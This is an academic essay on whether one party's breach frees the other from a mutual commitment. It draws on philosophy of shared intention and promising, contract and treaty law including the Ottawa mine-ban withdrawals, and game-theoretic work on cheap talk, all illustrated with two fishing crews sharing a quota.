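It is also doubtful that an intention gives anyone a reason. Bratman raised the bootstrapping objection in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), and John Broome has pressed it since. Suppose the north skipper decides, for no good reason, to paint his hull in the rain. If the decision gave him a reason, he could make any foolish act more reasonable just by deciding on it. Broome's solution is that rationality governs combinations of attitudes. A skipper who intends to be home by dark and believes this requires leaving at four must either intend to leave at four or give up the intention to be home by dark. Either satisfies the requirement, so it doesn't follow that he has a reason to leave at four.

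This objection also threatens Gilbert's claim about personal decisions, but on her theory the north crew at least cannot cancel a joint decision by itself. On Bratman's theory, the crew can drop its own intention. Doing so on a whim would violate the norm of stability, but once the crew has dropped the intention, it can keep fishing without being incoherent.

Intentions change reasons indirectly. The north skipper, having planned for a small catch, may have hired out his spare net, so going back to large catches would now cost him more. The south skipper may have made arrangements because of what the north skipper told him, and those arrangements give the north crew a different kind of reason.

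### Relying on the other crew

Facundo Alonso argues that mutual reliance is part of every shared intention. He defines reliance as treating something as given when one deliberates and plans. Only evidence can justify a belief, but a person can also rely on something for practical reasons, provided he does not have sufficient evidence that it is false. A north skipper who has heard nothing from across the bay may not be justified in believing that the south crew is complying. He can still reasonably rely on their compliance, because the plan is worth pursuing and he does not have sufficient evidence that they are breaking it.

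When one crew openly sticks to its plan, the other relies on it more. Alonso argues that people have good reason to want protection from losses they suffer by relying on assumptions that others have encouraged. Each crew must therefore warn the other in time, do its part, or compensate the other afterwards. This duty is weaker than an obligation to perform. If the north skipper announces on Friday that his boat will fish without limit from Monday, and the south crew has not yet turned down any work because of the quota, he may have fully met his duty. But the south crew signed to reduce the total catch from the bay, and a timely warning does not protect the stock.

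The north crew's obligation here depends on how much the south crew relies on it and stands to lose. Once the south crew has sold twenty tonnes in advance, it needs the fish and may rely on the north crew's restraint more heavily than before, which could oddly strengthen the north crew's obligation. Alonso can avoid this result because he holds that special circumstances such as deceit can prevent these obligations from arising, and using a partner's restraint to fill a forbidden order is a strong candidate for such an exception. The south crew has also stopped intending the joint plan, so the two crews no longer share an intention.

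One doubt about Bratman's account, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is whether someone who treats a partner's intentions as things to be predicted is really acting with that partner. Abraham Roth's theory rests on the idea that one participant can act on another's intention in much the same direct way as on his own, rather than on predictions or losses. Someone who decided last night to leave at six acts on that decision when he gets up to go, without consulting it as evidence of what he will probably do. Similarly, if two people are out walking and one decides that they will turn back at the bridge, Roth thinks the other can turn on the strength of that decision without making a separate one. The encyclopedia compares the mechanism to a command, and uses Roth's term "contralateral commitment" for what one participant then has towards the other.

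In the bay, the north crew could keep to ten tonnes this week because the south skipper intends that both crews do so, without working out each morning how likely he is to comply. But this requires the skipper to still have that intention, and he no longer does once he has signed with the cannery. Roth's theory is also open to a version of the bootstrapping objection, since adopting a foolish plan from someone else does not make the plan any wiser.

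### Scanlon's Principle F

Bratman explains many of the obligations in shared activity by the Principle of Fidelity, or Principle F, which T. M. Scanlon proposed for promises. Cholbi (2013) sets out the principle in full in *A plethora of promises*. Its conditions are as follows, with the north crew as the party giving its word.

1. The north crew voluntarily and intentionally leads the south crew to expect that it will keep to ten tonnes unless the south crew agrees otherwise.
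2. The north crew knows that the south crew wants to be assured of this.
3. The north crew acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to believe that it has succeeded.
4. The south crew knows that the north crew has these intentions and beliefs.
5. The north crew intends the south crew to know this, and knows that it does.
6. The south crew knows that the north crew has this knowledge and intention.

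If all six conditions hold, the north crew must keep to ten tonnes unless it has a special justification for not doing so or the south crew consents. The last three conditions require openness, which excludes, for example, a north skipper who secretly hopes to influence his neighbour by leaving his logbook where the neighbour will find it.

Principle F requires performance where Alonso's principle would often accept a warning. Scanlon supports the stronger requirement with the example of a guilty secret, summarised in *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes. A man asks someone who knows an embarrassing story about him to promise not to tell it. He would have acted the same way without the promise, so he loses nothing by relying on it. But he wants the story to stay secret, and a warning that it will be told doesn't give him that. The south crew has the same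 kind of interest in what the north crew takes from the bay.

The six conditions require the south crew only to expect the north crew's restraint, want to be assured of it and understand that the north crew is trying to assure it, whatever the south crew does itself. A crew that is cheating can meet all of these requirements, and probably wants the assurance more than an honest crew does, since the north crew's restraint leaves it more fish to take. So the reason Principle F gives the north crew rests on an assurance that can remain in place after the south crew stops complying.

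Default could still matter in two ways. The north crew may have led its neighbour to expect only that it would keep to ten tonnes as long as the neighbour did, in which case it disappoints no expectation by fishing on after the neighbour defaults. Or the default may count as a special justification. Scanlon defends Principle F on contractualist grounds, as a principle that nobody seeking agreement on rules of conduct could reasonably reject. A crew could reasonably reject a version that required it to keep faith with partners who had already cheated it.

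Utilitarians can accept something like Principle F for a different reason, which is that assurance usually increases well-being. Whether to keep an agreement with a cheat then depends on the consequences, including any loss of trust in the harbour. But Cholbi points out that if the benefits of assurance oblige people to keep promises, they will often oblige people to make promises too. His example is Ned and Matilda, who are perfectly suited but wary of long relationships, and would be happier and more secure if they married. On the utilitarian account, each may have a duty to promise to marry the other. Yet most people think that Ned and Matilda are free to stay single, and that a crew is free to refuse to sign a quota.

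### Promises that nobody believes

Suppose the north crew has broken every agreement it ever made. This year its skipper sincerely promises to keep to ten tonnes. The south skipper doesn't expect the north crew to comply, and signs only because the harbour master is watching. The north skipper can see that he isn't believed, so he has no good reason to think he has given any assurance. The third condition therefore fails, and Principle F does not require him to keep his word.

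Yet most of us would say that he has promised and ought to keep his promise, and that his bad record makes keeping it more important. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, objects on similar grounds that Scanlon's theory wrongly denies some people the ability to make binding promises, and proposes a modified version. Liberman (2020) calls a case marginal for a theory if the theory cannot easily explain why the promise has any moral force, and argues that each of the most popular theories has such cases. For Hume, who grounds the duty in the promisor's interest in being trusted, an obvious candidate is a breach that nobody will ever discover, as could easily happen in a bay where the boats fish out of sight.

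In a mutual commitment, distrust can prevent both obligations from arising. If each skipper openly distrusts the other, neither gives the other any assurance, so neither has an obligation under Principle F. Each is then right to think that the other has no promissory reason to comply, even though they have signed the same document as two skippers who trust each other.

Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace, in *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003), argue that Principle F is circular even for crews that trust each other. Under the principle, the north crew has an obligation only if the south crew expects it to comply. A reasonable south crew needs grounds for that expectation. In the central cases of promising, the ground is supposed to be that the north crew will recognise an obligation to keep its word. But this obligation doesn't exist until the south crew has the expectation, so each presupposes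 the other.

The circle does not arise when the promisor is known to have another motive to comply. If the north crew's hold takes only ten tonnes, the south crew can expect restraint for that reason, and the conditions of Principle F may then be met. But in that case the south crew did not need a promise from the north crew.

Scanlon tries to avoid the circularity by starting with a weaker duty, the duty to take care not to mislead people about what one will do. Because the north skipper would violate that duty if he announced a plan he didn't have, the announcement gives the south crew some grounds to expect compliance. Principle F can then turn the expectation into an obligation. But a skipper can be honest about his plan on Monday and change it on Thursday. If the duty of care concerns only his honesty, the south crew doesn't yet have the assurance it wanted.

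A different reply is that the circle is harmless. If the south crew expects the north crew to comply, the north crew has an obligation to do so, and because it is conscientious, it will. The expectation is therefore self-fulfilling, but the opposite expectation would be too. If the south crew did not expect compliance, the north crew would have no obligation and might well not comply. As in a stag hunt, there are two consistent outcomes, and the south crew still needs evidence about which one it is in.

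Encarnacion defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity, though he rejects the original theory on other grounds. Kolodny and Wallace propose a hybrid account that combines Principle F with a social practice. People in the harbour generally keep promises and have a duty not to abuse the practice, which gives the south crew its initial reason to expect the north crew to comply. Principle F then adds an obligation that the north crew owes to the south crew. If the hybrid account is right, the north crew has two obligations, and the south crew's default might end only the one owed to the south crew.

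David Owens and Seana Shiffrin hold that a promise can bind without creating any expectation. Owens thinks that the promisee gains authority over part of what the promisor does, and that people have an interest in such authority apart from any interest in knowing what will happen. Shiffrin similarly thinks that a promisor transfers the right to decide whether to do the thing promised. She argues that people need the power to transfer this right in order to conduct close relationships on good terms, so the moral force of promises need not be derived from a convention, as it is by writers in Hume's tradition. On either view, the north skipper's promise can bind despite the skipper's terrible record, because the south skipper can acquire the right to ten tonnes' restraint without believing he will get it.

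These theories may seem to let people create reasons from nothing, which the skipper could not do by deciding to paint in the rain. But unlike the skipper, a promisor can't withdraw by changing his mind, because the promisee now has the power to release him. Still, the usefulness of being able to bind oneself doesn't obviously show that there is a reason to keep every promise, including one that nobody believes or cares about.

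On these views, the north crew's reason depends on whether the south crew has released it, and cheating is not a release. If the north crew unconditionally transferred its right to decide, the south crew still has that right after landing twenty tonnes, just as a buyer who misbehaves keeps what he has bought. To show that the north crew is no longer bound, Owens or Shiffrin would need to find a condition in the original promise or argue that the south crew forfeited its authority by abusing the arrangement. Forfeiture is plausible, but it is an additional moral claim that doesn't follow from the idea of a transfer.

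### Asking what "we" should do

All these theories start from what one crew owes or intends towards the other, whereas team reasoning starts from what the two should do together. Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold developed it to explain choices that standard game theory handles badly. Suppose the two crews must use the same radio channel and cannot confer. If both pick the clear channel they get 2 each, if both pick the noisy one they get 1 each, and otherwise they get nothing. In this game, called Hi-Lo, the clear channel is the obvious choice, but a crew that asks what is best for itself given the other's choice learns only that it should match the other. A team reasoner asks what the two crews should do, concludes that both should pick the clear channel, and picks it.

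Asking the same question appears to solve the prisoner's dilemma. In the payoffs given earlier, the two crews together get 6 if both comply, 5 if only one does, and 4 if neither does. The best answer for the pair is "We should both comply", so a team reasoner complies.

Team reasoning can go badly if the other party isn't doing it. Bacharach therefore described a circumspect version, in which a team reasoner allows for the chance that others will not reason this way and chooses the rule that is best for the group given that chance. Suppose each crew independently has a probability w of being a team reasoner and defaults if it is not. In the stag hunt, the combined payoff is 8 if both comply, 3 if only one does and 6 if neither does. If team reasoners comply, the pair's expected payoff is 8w² + 6w(1 − w) + 6(1 − w)². This is more than the 6 from mutual default only when w is above three quarters,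 the same level of confidence that a self-interested crew needed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the pair can expect a total of 4 + 2w if team reasoners comply, which is more than 4 whenever w is above zero. The total rises by 1 even when the north crew complies alone. But the south crew then gets 4 and the north crew gets 1, so the north crew has made itself worse off than under mutual default for the benefit of the crew that cheated it.

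In Sugden's more cautious version, members should reason as a team only if they have reason to believe that the others will too. Their aim is mutual benefit, which a larger total does not guarantee. To estimate what that might take, we can compare the north crew's prospects if it complies with the 2 it would get if both defaulted. It can expect 3w + (1 − w), or 1 + 2w, which exceeds 2 only if w is above one half. The south crew's confidence in the north crew matters in the same way, so each has to judge how confident the other is in it.

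Signing could help here without creating any obligation. It gives each crew some evidence that the other has asked what they should do together and has reached the same answer. However, a crew that already had that evidence would have the same reason to comply even if nobody had signed.

### The four cases

The table shows whether, on each account, the north crew's relationship with the south crew gives it a reason to keep to ten tonnes. It leaves out the north crew's older interest in the stock.

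| Account | South complies | South's conduct unknown | South will clearly default | South has defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared intention (Bratman) | Coherence requires it, unless north drops the plan | The same, if north can still predict south's intention | No | No, unless the default was a mistake |
| Mutual reliance (Alonso) | Yes, though a warning or compensation may do instead | The same | At most a duty to warn | At most a duty to warn |
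| Acting on another's intention (Roth) | Yes | Yes, while south's intention stands | No | No, unless the default was a mistake |
| Principle F (Scanlon) | Yes, if south has its assurance | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, unless there is a special justification | Depends on what north led south to expect |
| Authority over the promisor (Owens, Shiffrin) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the promise had a condition or south forfeits its right |
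| Cautious team reasoning | Yes, if south is reasoning as a team member | Only with enough confidence | No | No, unless confidence returns |

The accounts differ most when the south crew has signed with the cannery but not yet passed its quota. For Bratman and Roth, the south crew no longer intends to keep to its quota, so the north crew loses its reason to keep to its own, although nobody has broken the agreement. The north crew could then start landing extra fish, and a south skipper who was having doubts about the cannery deal would lose his reason to back out. A promissory obligation lasts longer, which gives the south crew time to back out, but in the meantime the north crew bears the risk that it won't.

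After a default, what Principle F requires depends on what the skippers said on the quay, or would have said if asked. A south skipper who hears only "ten tonnes each" can hardly expect the north crew to keep holding back after it finds that he has landed twenty. If so, the north crew assured him only that it would comply while he did, and his default frees it. If he lands the extra fish at night and nobody finds out, the north crew's obligation has still lapsed, but its skipper, unaware of the default, turns for home at ten tonnes because he thinks he is obliged to.

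## When one side's breach frees the other in contract and treaty law

Skippers who shake hands on "ten tonnes each" can leave open what happens if one cheats, but a judge who hears a claim between them has to decide. English courts once tended to hold each side to its promise whatever the other had done, but later allowed a serious breach by one side to free the other. The states that codified the law of treaties in 1969 adopted different rules for different kinds of treaty.

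### Promises that courts came to read together

An older question is whether one side can be bound while the other is not. In *Harrison v Cage* (1698), a man sued a woman who had promised to marry him and then married someone else. The court reasoned that either both promises were binding or neither was, so she was as liable as a man would have been. The Irish Law Reform Commission described the same rule in *The Law Relating to Breach of Promise of Marriage*: one person's promise to marry does not bind until the other also promises. This rule makes each side's promise conditional on the other side signing, but it does not settle what the north crew owes once both have signed and twenty tonnes are on the quay.

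One answer was that the two promises were independent. A party who had broken his own promise could still sue on the other party's, and the other party had to bring a separate claim for the breach. The claimant's lawyer relied on this view before the Court of King's Bench in *Kingston v. Preston* (1773). The claimant had agreed to work for a silk merchant for 15 months at £200 a year. The merchant was then to hand over his business and stock, at a fair valuation, to the claimant and a partner of the merchant's choosing. Before the handover, the claimant was to provide good security for payments of £250 a month, which would continue until the value of the stock had fallen to £4,000. The merchant refused to hand over the business and, when sued, replied that the claimant had never given him sufficient security.

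The claimant's lawyer said that this was no defence, because the merchant could sue separately over the missing security. The merchant's lawyer replied that the claimant admittedly had no money. A right to sue him would have done little to compensate the merchant for the loss of his silk. Independent promises are tolerable when each side can collect damages from the other, because the two claims then roughly balance. When one side can't pay, or no court can make it pay, the party who complies bears the loss.

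Lord Mansfield, who gave the judgment, distinguished three arrangements. The promises may be independent, so that each side can sue for the other's breach but cannot use it as an excuse for not performing. One side's performance may be a condition of the other's, so that nobody can demand the later act until the earlier one has taken place. Or the two sides may have to perform at the same time. He held that which arrangement applies depends on what the parties evidently meant and the order in which the transaction requires them to act, not on where the clauses appear in the document. The merchant had dealt with Hobbes's worry about performing first by bargaining for security, so that he would not have to trust the claimant. The court respected those terms and ruled for him.

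When both sides must perform simultaneously, each can wait for ever without a breach, as with the two conditional promises in the bay. Mansfield conceded that it was "not certain that either is obliged to do the first act". He therefore treated a party who was ready to perform, and offered to, as having done his part, so that he could sue the one who refused. In a later case in the notes to the report, a buyer of malt could sue for non-delivery by showing that he had asked for the malt and was ready and willing to pay, even if he had not put down the money. This works well for a sale but less well for a promise of restraint, because the north crew can't offer a week of not fishing and then take it back if the south crew offers nothing in return.

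Mansfield's approach allows promises to be dependent or independent, whereas Gilbert makes interdependence part of every ordinary agreement. Under Mansfield's approach, the north skipper's position after a default depends on the purpose of the bargain. A court would probably find that each crew gave up fish to get the other's restraint, and so would read the promises as dependent even though neither skipper had said they were.

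### The option to end a contract

If every broken promise freed the other side, a party who regretted a contract could escape it by finding some small breach. The notes to *Kingston* record a limit that the courts soon adopted. A promise is a condition of the other side's duty if it concerns the whole of what each side is giving and getting. In one case outside this rule, a man agreed to pay £500 to a patent holder who undertook to teach him a bleaching method and let him use it. The court held that the patent holder could claim the money without showing that he had given the lessons.

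Modern English law keeps this distinction between serious and minor breaches. The innocent party can claim damages for either, but it must go on performing unless the breach is serious, in which case it can end the contract. The parties can agree in advance which terms are important enough that any breach of them counts as serious. Where they have not, the Court of Appeal's test in *Hongkong Fir* (1962) is whether the breach deprives the innocent party of substantially the whole benefit it was supposed to get. Exceeding the quota by half a tonne in one week would hardly do that, though exceeding it by that much every week might.

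Even a serious breach does not end the contract automatically. The innocent party chooses whether to end it or hold the other side to it, and can claim damages either way. The south crew therefore can't get out of the remaining seventeen weeks by overfishing in the third week, as it could if default automatically ended a joint commitment. But if the north crew chooses to hold the south crew to those weeks, it must keep to the quota itself.

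The option also lets the north crew end its duty by its own decision, though the duty still exists until the crew makes that choice. By Gilbert's test, a duty the crew can end this way is not an obligation. It is closer to Sophia's plan to have lunch at Cafe Rosso. So a lawyer who says that the contract survives the breach is right, but that doesn't show that the innocent party must perform.

Civil-law systems have long recognised a milder response, the defence of non-performance, which lets a party withhold its performance until the other offers what it owes. In TransLex, a collection of principles of international commercial law at the University of Cologne, the defence applies to obligations that depend on each other, such as delivering goods and paying for them. Here too, whether two obligations are linked in this way depends on what the contract means. A party that has received part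 of what it was due cannot withhold everything over a trivial shortfall, because that would be contrary to good faith. One of the TransLex sample clauses gives the innocent party "the right, but not the obligation" to withhold.

Withholding performance suspends a duty without ending the contract, and the duty returns when the other side performs. A seller who keeps the goods in a warehouse for a month can still deliver them in full. But if the north crew stops holding back for a month, it can't put the extra fish back. When the commitment is to refrain from something, the temporary remedy may permanently damage whatever the parties were protecting.

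### What treaty law allows after a breach

Governments face the same choices, usually without a court that can compel the other side to appear. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the consequences of breach, but it covers only a "material" breach, meaning an unauthorised repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose (FCDO, 1980).

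| Kind of treaty or provision | Who may respond to a material breach | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty between two states | The other state | Invoke the breach as a ground for ending or suspending the treaty |
| Treaty among several states | All the others, if they agree unanimously | Suspend or end the treaty, either with the defaulter alone or among everyone |
| Treaty among several states, where the breach specially affects one of them | The affected state | Invoke the breach as a ground for suspending the treaty between itself and the defaulter |
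| Treaty in which one party's breach radically changes every party's position | Any state except the defaulter | Invoke the breach as a ground for suspending its own obligations |
| Protections of the human person in humanitarian treaties | No state under these rules | Nothing under these rules |

The wording goes back to a draft by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that prepares such codes. The Commission explained in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) that lawyers disagreed about how broad the right to end a treaty over a breach should be. Some thought that without effective courts an innocent state needed a general right to end the treaty as a sanction. Others feared that a state would allege a trivial or invented breach to escape a treaty it had come to dislike. Past disputes supported this fear, since in many of them the state that denounced the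 treaty had decided to leave for other reasons and did not want to discuss the law.

The case law was thin. In 1937, Belgium argued before the international court that the Netherlands could no longer rely on a treaty about the river Meuse, because the Dutch had themselves built works that broke it. The court found no Dutch breach and so did not decide the argument. One dissenting judge, Anzilotti, thought the principle behind it so just and so widely recognised that it must apply between states. In another case, Peru claimed that Chile had released it from a promised plebiscite by obstructing the vote. The arbitrator, the American president Calvin Coolidge, ruled that only very serious abuses could have that effect and that Peru had not shown any.

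The International Law Commission therefore agreed that a breach, however serious, does not by itself end a treaty. An innocent state has to "invoke" the breach, which means making a claim that others may dispute, rather than simply declare the treaty over. Under the Convention, it must tell the other parties what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months unless the matter is especially urgent. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. Suspending a treaty leaves the legal relationship intact, and the parties must not do anything that would tend to obstruct a return to the treaty. If the two crews were states, the north crew could suspend the quota and land more fish, but arguably could not take so many that none were left to share.

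Suppose the rules for treaties among several states applied to the ten villages that signed a quota together. One village's default would not automatically free the other nine, and the defaulter could not veto their response. If all nine agreed, they could end the quota for everyone, or end it only towards the defaulter and keep it among themselves. Gilbert's theory seemed to require a new commitment for the nine to keep it. A village that suffered most from the breach could also act alone, but only against the defaulter. The International Law Commission set this limit because the other parties, here eight villages, had done nothing wrong and still had an interest in that village's compliance.

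Some obligations cannot be suspended against one party alone. Suppose ten states give up a type of missile and one of them starts building it. If a neighbour responds by building its own, it breaks its promise to the eight complying states as well as to the defaulter. If it refrains for the sake of those eight, it stays exposed to the defaulter's missiles. With disarmament treaties in mind, the International Law Commission proposed that any innocent party to such a treaty could suspend it towards everyone. A fishing quota may work similarly, since a state cannot take extra fish from the defaulter alone.

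The 1966 draft allowed each innocent party in these cases to suspend the treaty. The version that states adopted three years later only lets it invoke the breach as a ground for suspension. So even under a disarmament treaty, where the case for release after another party's breach is strongest, release isn't automatic. A state frightened by the breach must still give reasons and normally wait.

The exception for humanitarian provisions was not in the draft. It covers, among other things, rules that forbid reprisals against people whom a treaty protects. If one army kills its prisoners, the other must still spare the prisoners it holds. Freeing the second state from this obligation would harm prisoners who did not break the treaty, and their government's breach gives nobody a complaint against them. These provisions come closest to giving each party an independent reason to comply, because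 a state takes on the obligation by joining the treaty and keeps it even after another party breaches it.

A less noticed rule also separates joining from complying. Many treaties come into force only after a certain number of states have ratified them, which protects early signatories from being bound alone. But under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership later falls below that number, unless its text provides otherwise.

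### The mine-ban treaty and its withdrawals

The Ottawa mine-ban treaty shows how far drafters can separate a state's obligations from the conduct of other states, and what may happen when that conduct becomes threatening. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed it, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). It forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They accepted this although several military powers, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, have not joined (Dzheripa, 2026, *Finland finally withdraws from the convention banning anti-personnel mines*).

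Russia is not a member of the Ottawa treaty, so its use of mines in Ukraine does not breach the treaty, and no member can invoke Article 60 because of it. Members are bound by the ban whether or not outsiders use mines. If Russia had been a member, lawyers would have had to decide whether the ban is mainly a disarmament measure, which other members can suspend after a large breach, or mainly a protection for civilians, which they can't. The treaty's members have since taken a position close to the second view.

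Article 20 does allow a state to withdraw. The state must fully explain its reasons, and its obligations end six months after the United Nations receives the notice. If the state is in an armed conflict at that point, it remains bound until the conflict ends. Withdrawal does not affect its duties under other rules of international law.

No country used this clause for more than a quarter of a century. In June 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of the first withdrawals in the treaty's history (Ichikawa 2025, *Statement by the 22MSP President*). They left on 27 December, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG. Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026, and Poland gave notice in August and left on 20 February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

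Estonia's government gave "the deteriorated security situation" as its reason in the notice that the United Nations published as *Estonia* (2025). In a statement quoted by prm.ua's *Baltic countries notify UN of withdrawal from anti-personnel mine ban convention*, Lithuania's foreign minister called Russia the greatest long-term threat to Europe. Poland's defence minister came closest to arguing from reciprocity. ABC Color's *Polonia volverá a fabricar y usar minas antipersonas* (2026) reports that he said Poland could not accept an "asymmetry" in which humanitarian rules restricted it while Russia laid mines on a huge scale.

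These statements are evidence about motives, but they do not show that Russia's position outside the treaty was enough to make the commitment collapse. Latvia's notice, published by the United Nations as *Latvia* (2025), says that Latvia joined in 2005 and had fulfilled its obligations since. Russia was outside the treaty throughout those two decades, but the Baltic governments came to think it more dangerous to go without mines next to a neighbour that had them and had launched a full-scale invasion.

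Lawyers dispute whether fear of a neighbour is a good enough reason to leave the treaty. Pierini (2025) argues that withdrawal on national-security grounds lacks sufficient legal justification and undermines the core principles of humanitarian law. According to a legal analysis in Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium*, Article 20 lets a state at peace leave if it fully explains its reasons, which is not a high bar. The text favours the second reading, since it requires an explanation but sets no test for it. Pierini's objection is a stronger argument that governments should stay than that they cannot legally leave.

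Ukraine was already at war, so any withdrawal from the mine-ban treaty could not have taken effect until the war ended. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. According to Dzheripa, its foreign ministry said that the treaty limited Ukraine's right to defend itself and that there was no Russian aggression when Ukraine joined. The Vienna Convention allows states to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations.

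According to *States Parties Affirm*, a report by the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), the other members rejected the suspension at their meeting in Geneva later that year, concluding that the treaty does not permit it and that Ukraine remains bound. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia had formally objected. NPA argued that accepting the suspension would let countries set their duties aside in wartime, exactly when civilians need them. Ukraine still maintained in December 2026 that it had suspended the treaty, according to Global Rift.

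### Exit in place of reciprocity

Five states that feared an attack have freed themselves from the treaty, while the state under attack has not. This follows from a clause meant to make the ban hold in wartime, and it gives a government that fears war a reason to leave early. Poland's prime minister said, according to ABC Color, that his country's border defences would allow it to mine the frontier within 48 hours of an imminent threat. But leaving the treaty took six months, so a government that waited for such a threat might have been at war before its withdrawal took effect.

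Withdrawal therefore serves some of the purposes that reciprocity serves elsewhere, but less precisely. A state that invokes a breach has to point to a serious violation by another party, and can often limit its response to that party. A state that withdraws needs no violation, and it ends its obligation towards every member, including those that have kept their word, so withdrawing to guard against one neighbour can affect other members too. *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) reports what Finland intends to do now that it is free of its obligation. Finland's withdrawal also ended its promise to members that share no border with Russia.

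Suppose the crews adopted the same design. Each promises to take no more than ten tonnes a week whatever the other does, and either may leave on a month's notice. If the south crew exceeds its quota, the north crew must still keep to its own, because its reason to comply doesn't depend on the south crew's conduct. But it can give notice that evening, and its obligation will end a month later.

A longer notice period or the absence of an exit clause would make the commitment firmer. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty that is silent about withdrawal does not permit it unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, a state must give at least twelve months' notice. But a party with no lawful way out may break the agreement instead. When the International Law Commission defended release for changed circumstances, it warned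 that a state left without any legal relief might eventually act outside the law. A north crew that can leave on a month's notice at least has to tell its neighbour before it starts landing more fish.

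## How signing changes payoffs and expectations

A notice clause will restrain a crew that cares only about its earnings if ignoring the clause would cost it money. Otherwise the crew can start overfishing the same evening. Game theorists often begin with the second case, in which no court or harbour master enforces the agreement, neither skipper minds breaking his word, and signing leaves every payoff unchanged. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. It can still matter, because each crew may act differently once it has heard what the other intends.

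### Signatures that cost nothing to break

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) set two tests for a statement of intention. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to act on it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In a prisoner's dilemma, "we will keep to ten tonnes" fails both tests. The north crew earns more by overfishing even if the south crew believes its promise, and it wants the south crew to believe the promise even if it plans to break it. If signing doesn't change the payoffs, overfishing therefore remains the dominant strategy.

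In a stag hunt, the same statement is self-committing. If signing raises the north crew's confidence that its neighbour will comply from 60 to 80 per cent, past the three-quarters threshold found earlier, the crew has a reason to comply even though no payoff has changed. It would lose that reason if it learned of the south crew's contract with the cannery.

Robert Aumann, in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), denied that talk could do even this much in some stag hunts. In his example, R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0. A crew that plans to play safe by overfishing gets 8 if its neighbour complies and 7 if it doesn't, so it will sign to encourage its neighbour to comply. A crew that plans to comply will sign too. The signature therefore "conveys no information about what the players will do". Complying is the better choice only for a crew that is more than seven-eighths sure its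 neighbour will comply, so both may well go on overfishing.

The objection depends on T being greater than P. In the stag hunt used earlier, both are 3, so a crew that plans to overfish gains nothing by misleading its neighbour. In a real bay, T is probably greater, because a crew that overfishes would prefer its neighbour to leave more fish in the water.

One reply concerns whether a party decides what to do before or after it signs. Farrell had granted in 1988 that the objection is compelling if a party chooses its action before its message. But suppose the north skipper signs before he has decided what to do. If he expects the south crew to believe him and comply, he will get 9 by complying and only 8 by overfishing, so he now has a reason to do what he said.

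Ellingsen and Östling (2009), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, model people who reason only a few steps ahead and tell the truth when lying would gain them nothing. The most naive player acts at random and truthfully announces what he will do. A player one step up thinks everyone else is naive, so he believes what he hears. When he speaks, he expects the listener to ignore him, so he plays safe and says so. A player two steps up expects the listener to believe him, so he announces that he will comply, and complies. No player in this model both plans to default and expects to gain by hiding it, so one-way messages are honest.

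In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (1998), Charness tested the objection by having one player in each pair send a written statement of intention. Receivers who read that the sender would comply complied 94 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for players without messages. When everyone knew that the sender had to choose an action before writing the message, an announcement of compliance led to compliance only 52 per cent of the time. The results in that condition did not differ significantly from those without messages, which supports Farrell's point about order. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders announced compliance 80 per cent of the time, but 90 per cent of all choices were defaults.

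In a mutual commitment, however, both parties speak. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had both players announce their intentions at the same time in two stag hunts with nearly the same payoffs. In the first game, a defaulting player's payoff did not depend on what the other player did, and when both had announced that they would comply, players did so more than 96 per cent of the time. In the second, which had the structure of Aumann's example, they did so less than half the time. Complying in the second game also required slightly more confidence in the other player, but people behaved much the same in both games when they could not send messages, so Aumann's explanation is more likely.

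Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, found that pairs reached the better outcome 20 per cent of the time without messages, 90 per cent with a message from one player and 51 per cent with messages from both. When only one player stood to gain from the better outcome, the figures were 2, 27 and 28 per cent. So signing can move parties to the better equilibrium even if it doesn't change their payoffs, but it is less reliable when each party wants the other to comply regardless of what it plans to do itself, or when only one of them benefits.

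### A breach cost owed whatever the other does

Suppose a party that signs and then defaults loses c, whatever the other party does. Against a complier, it gets R by complying and T − c by defaulting, so complying is better if c exceeds T − R. Against a defaulter, it gets S by complying and P − c by defaulting, so complying is better if c exceeds P − S. If c exceeds both differences, compliance is dominant.

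In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, T − R and P − S are both 1, so any breach cost above 1 makes compliance dominant. The two thresholds differ in two other prisoner's dilemmas. In a high-temptation game, T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, so cheating a complier gains 2 and complying alone loses 1. In a high-risk game, they are 4, 3, 1 and −1, so cheating a complier gains 1 and complying alone loses 2.

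| Game | Breach cost | Against a complier: comply / default | Against a defaulter: comply / default | When complying is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High temptation | 0 | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 | Never |
| High temptation | 1.5 | 3 / 3.5 | 0 / −0.5 | Only against a defaulter |
| High temptation | 2.5 | 3 / 2.5 | 0 / −1.5 | Always |
| High risk | 0 | 3 / 4 | −1 / 1 | Never |
| High risk | 1.5 | 3 / 2.5 | −1 / −0.5 | Only against a complier |
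| High risk | 2.5 | 3 / 1.5 | −1 / −1.5 | Always |

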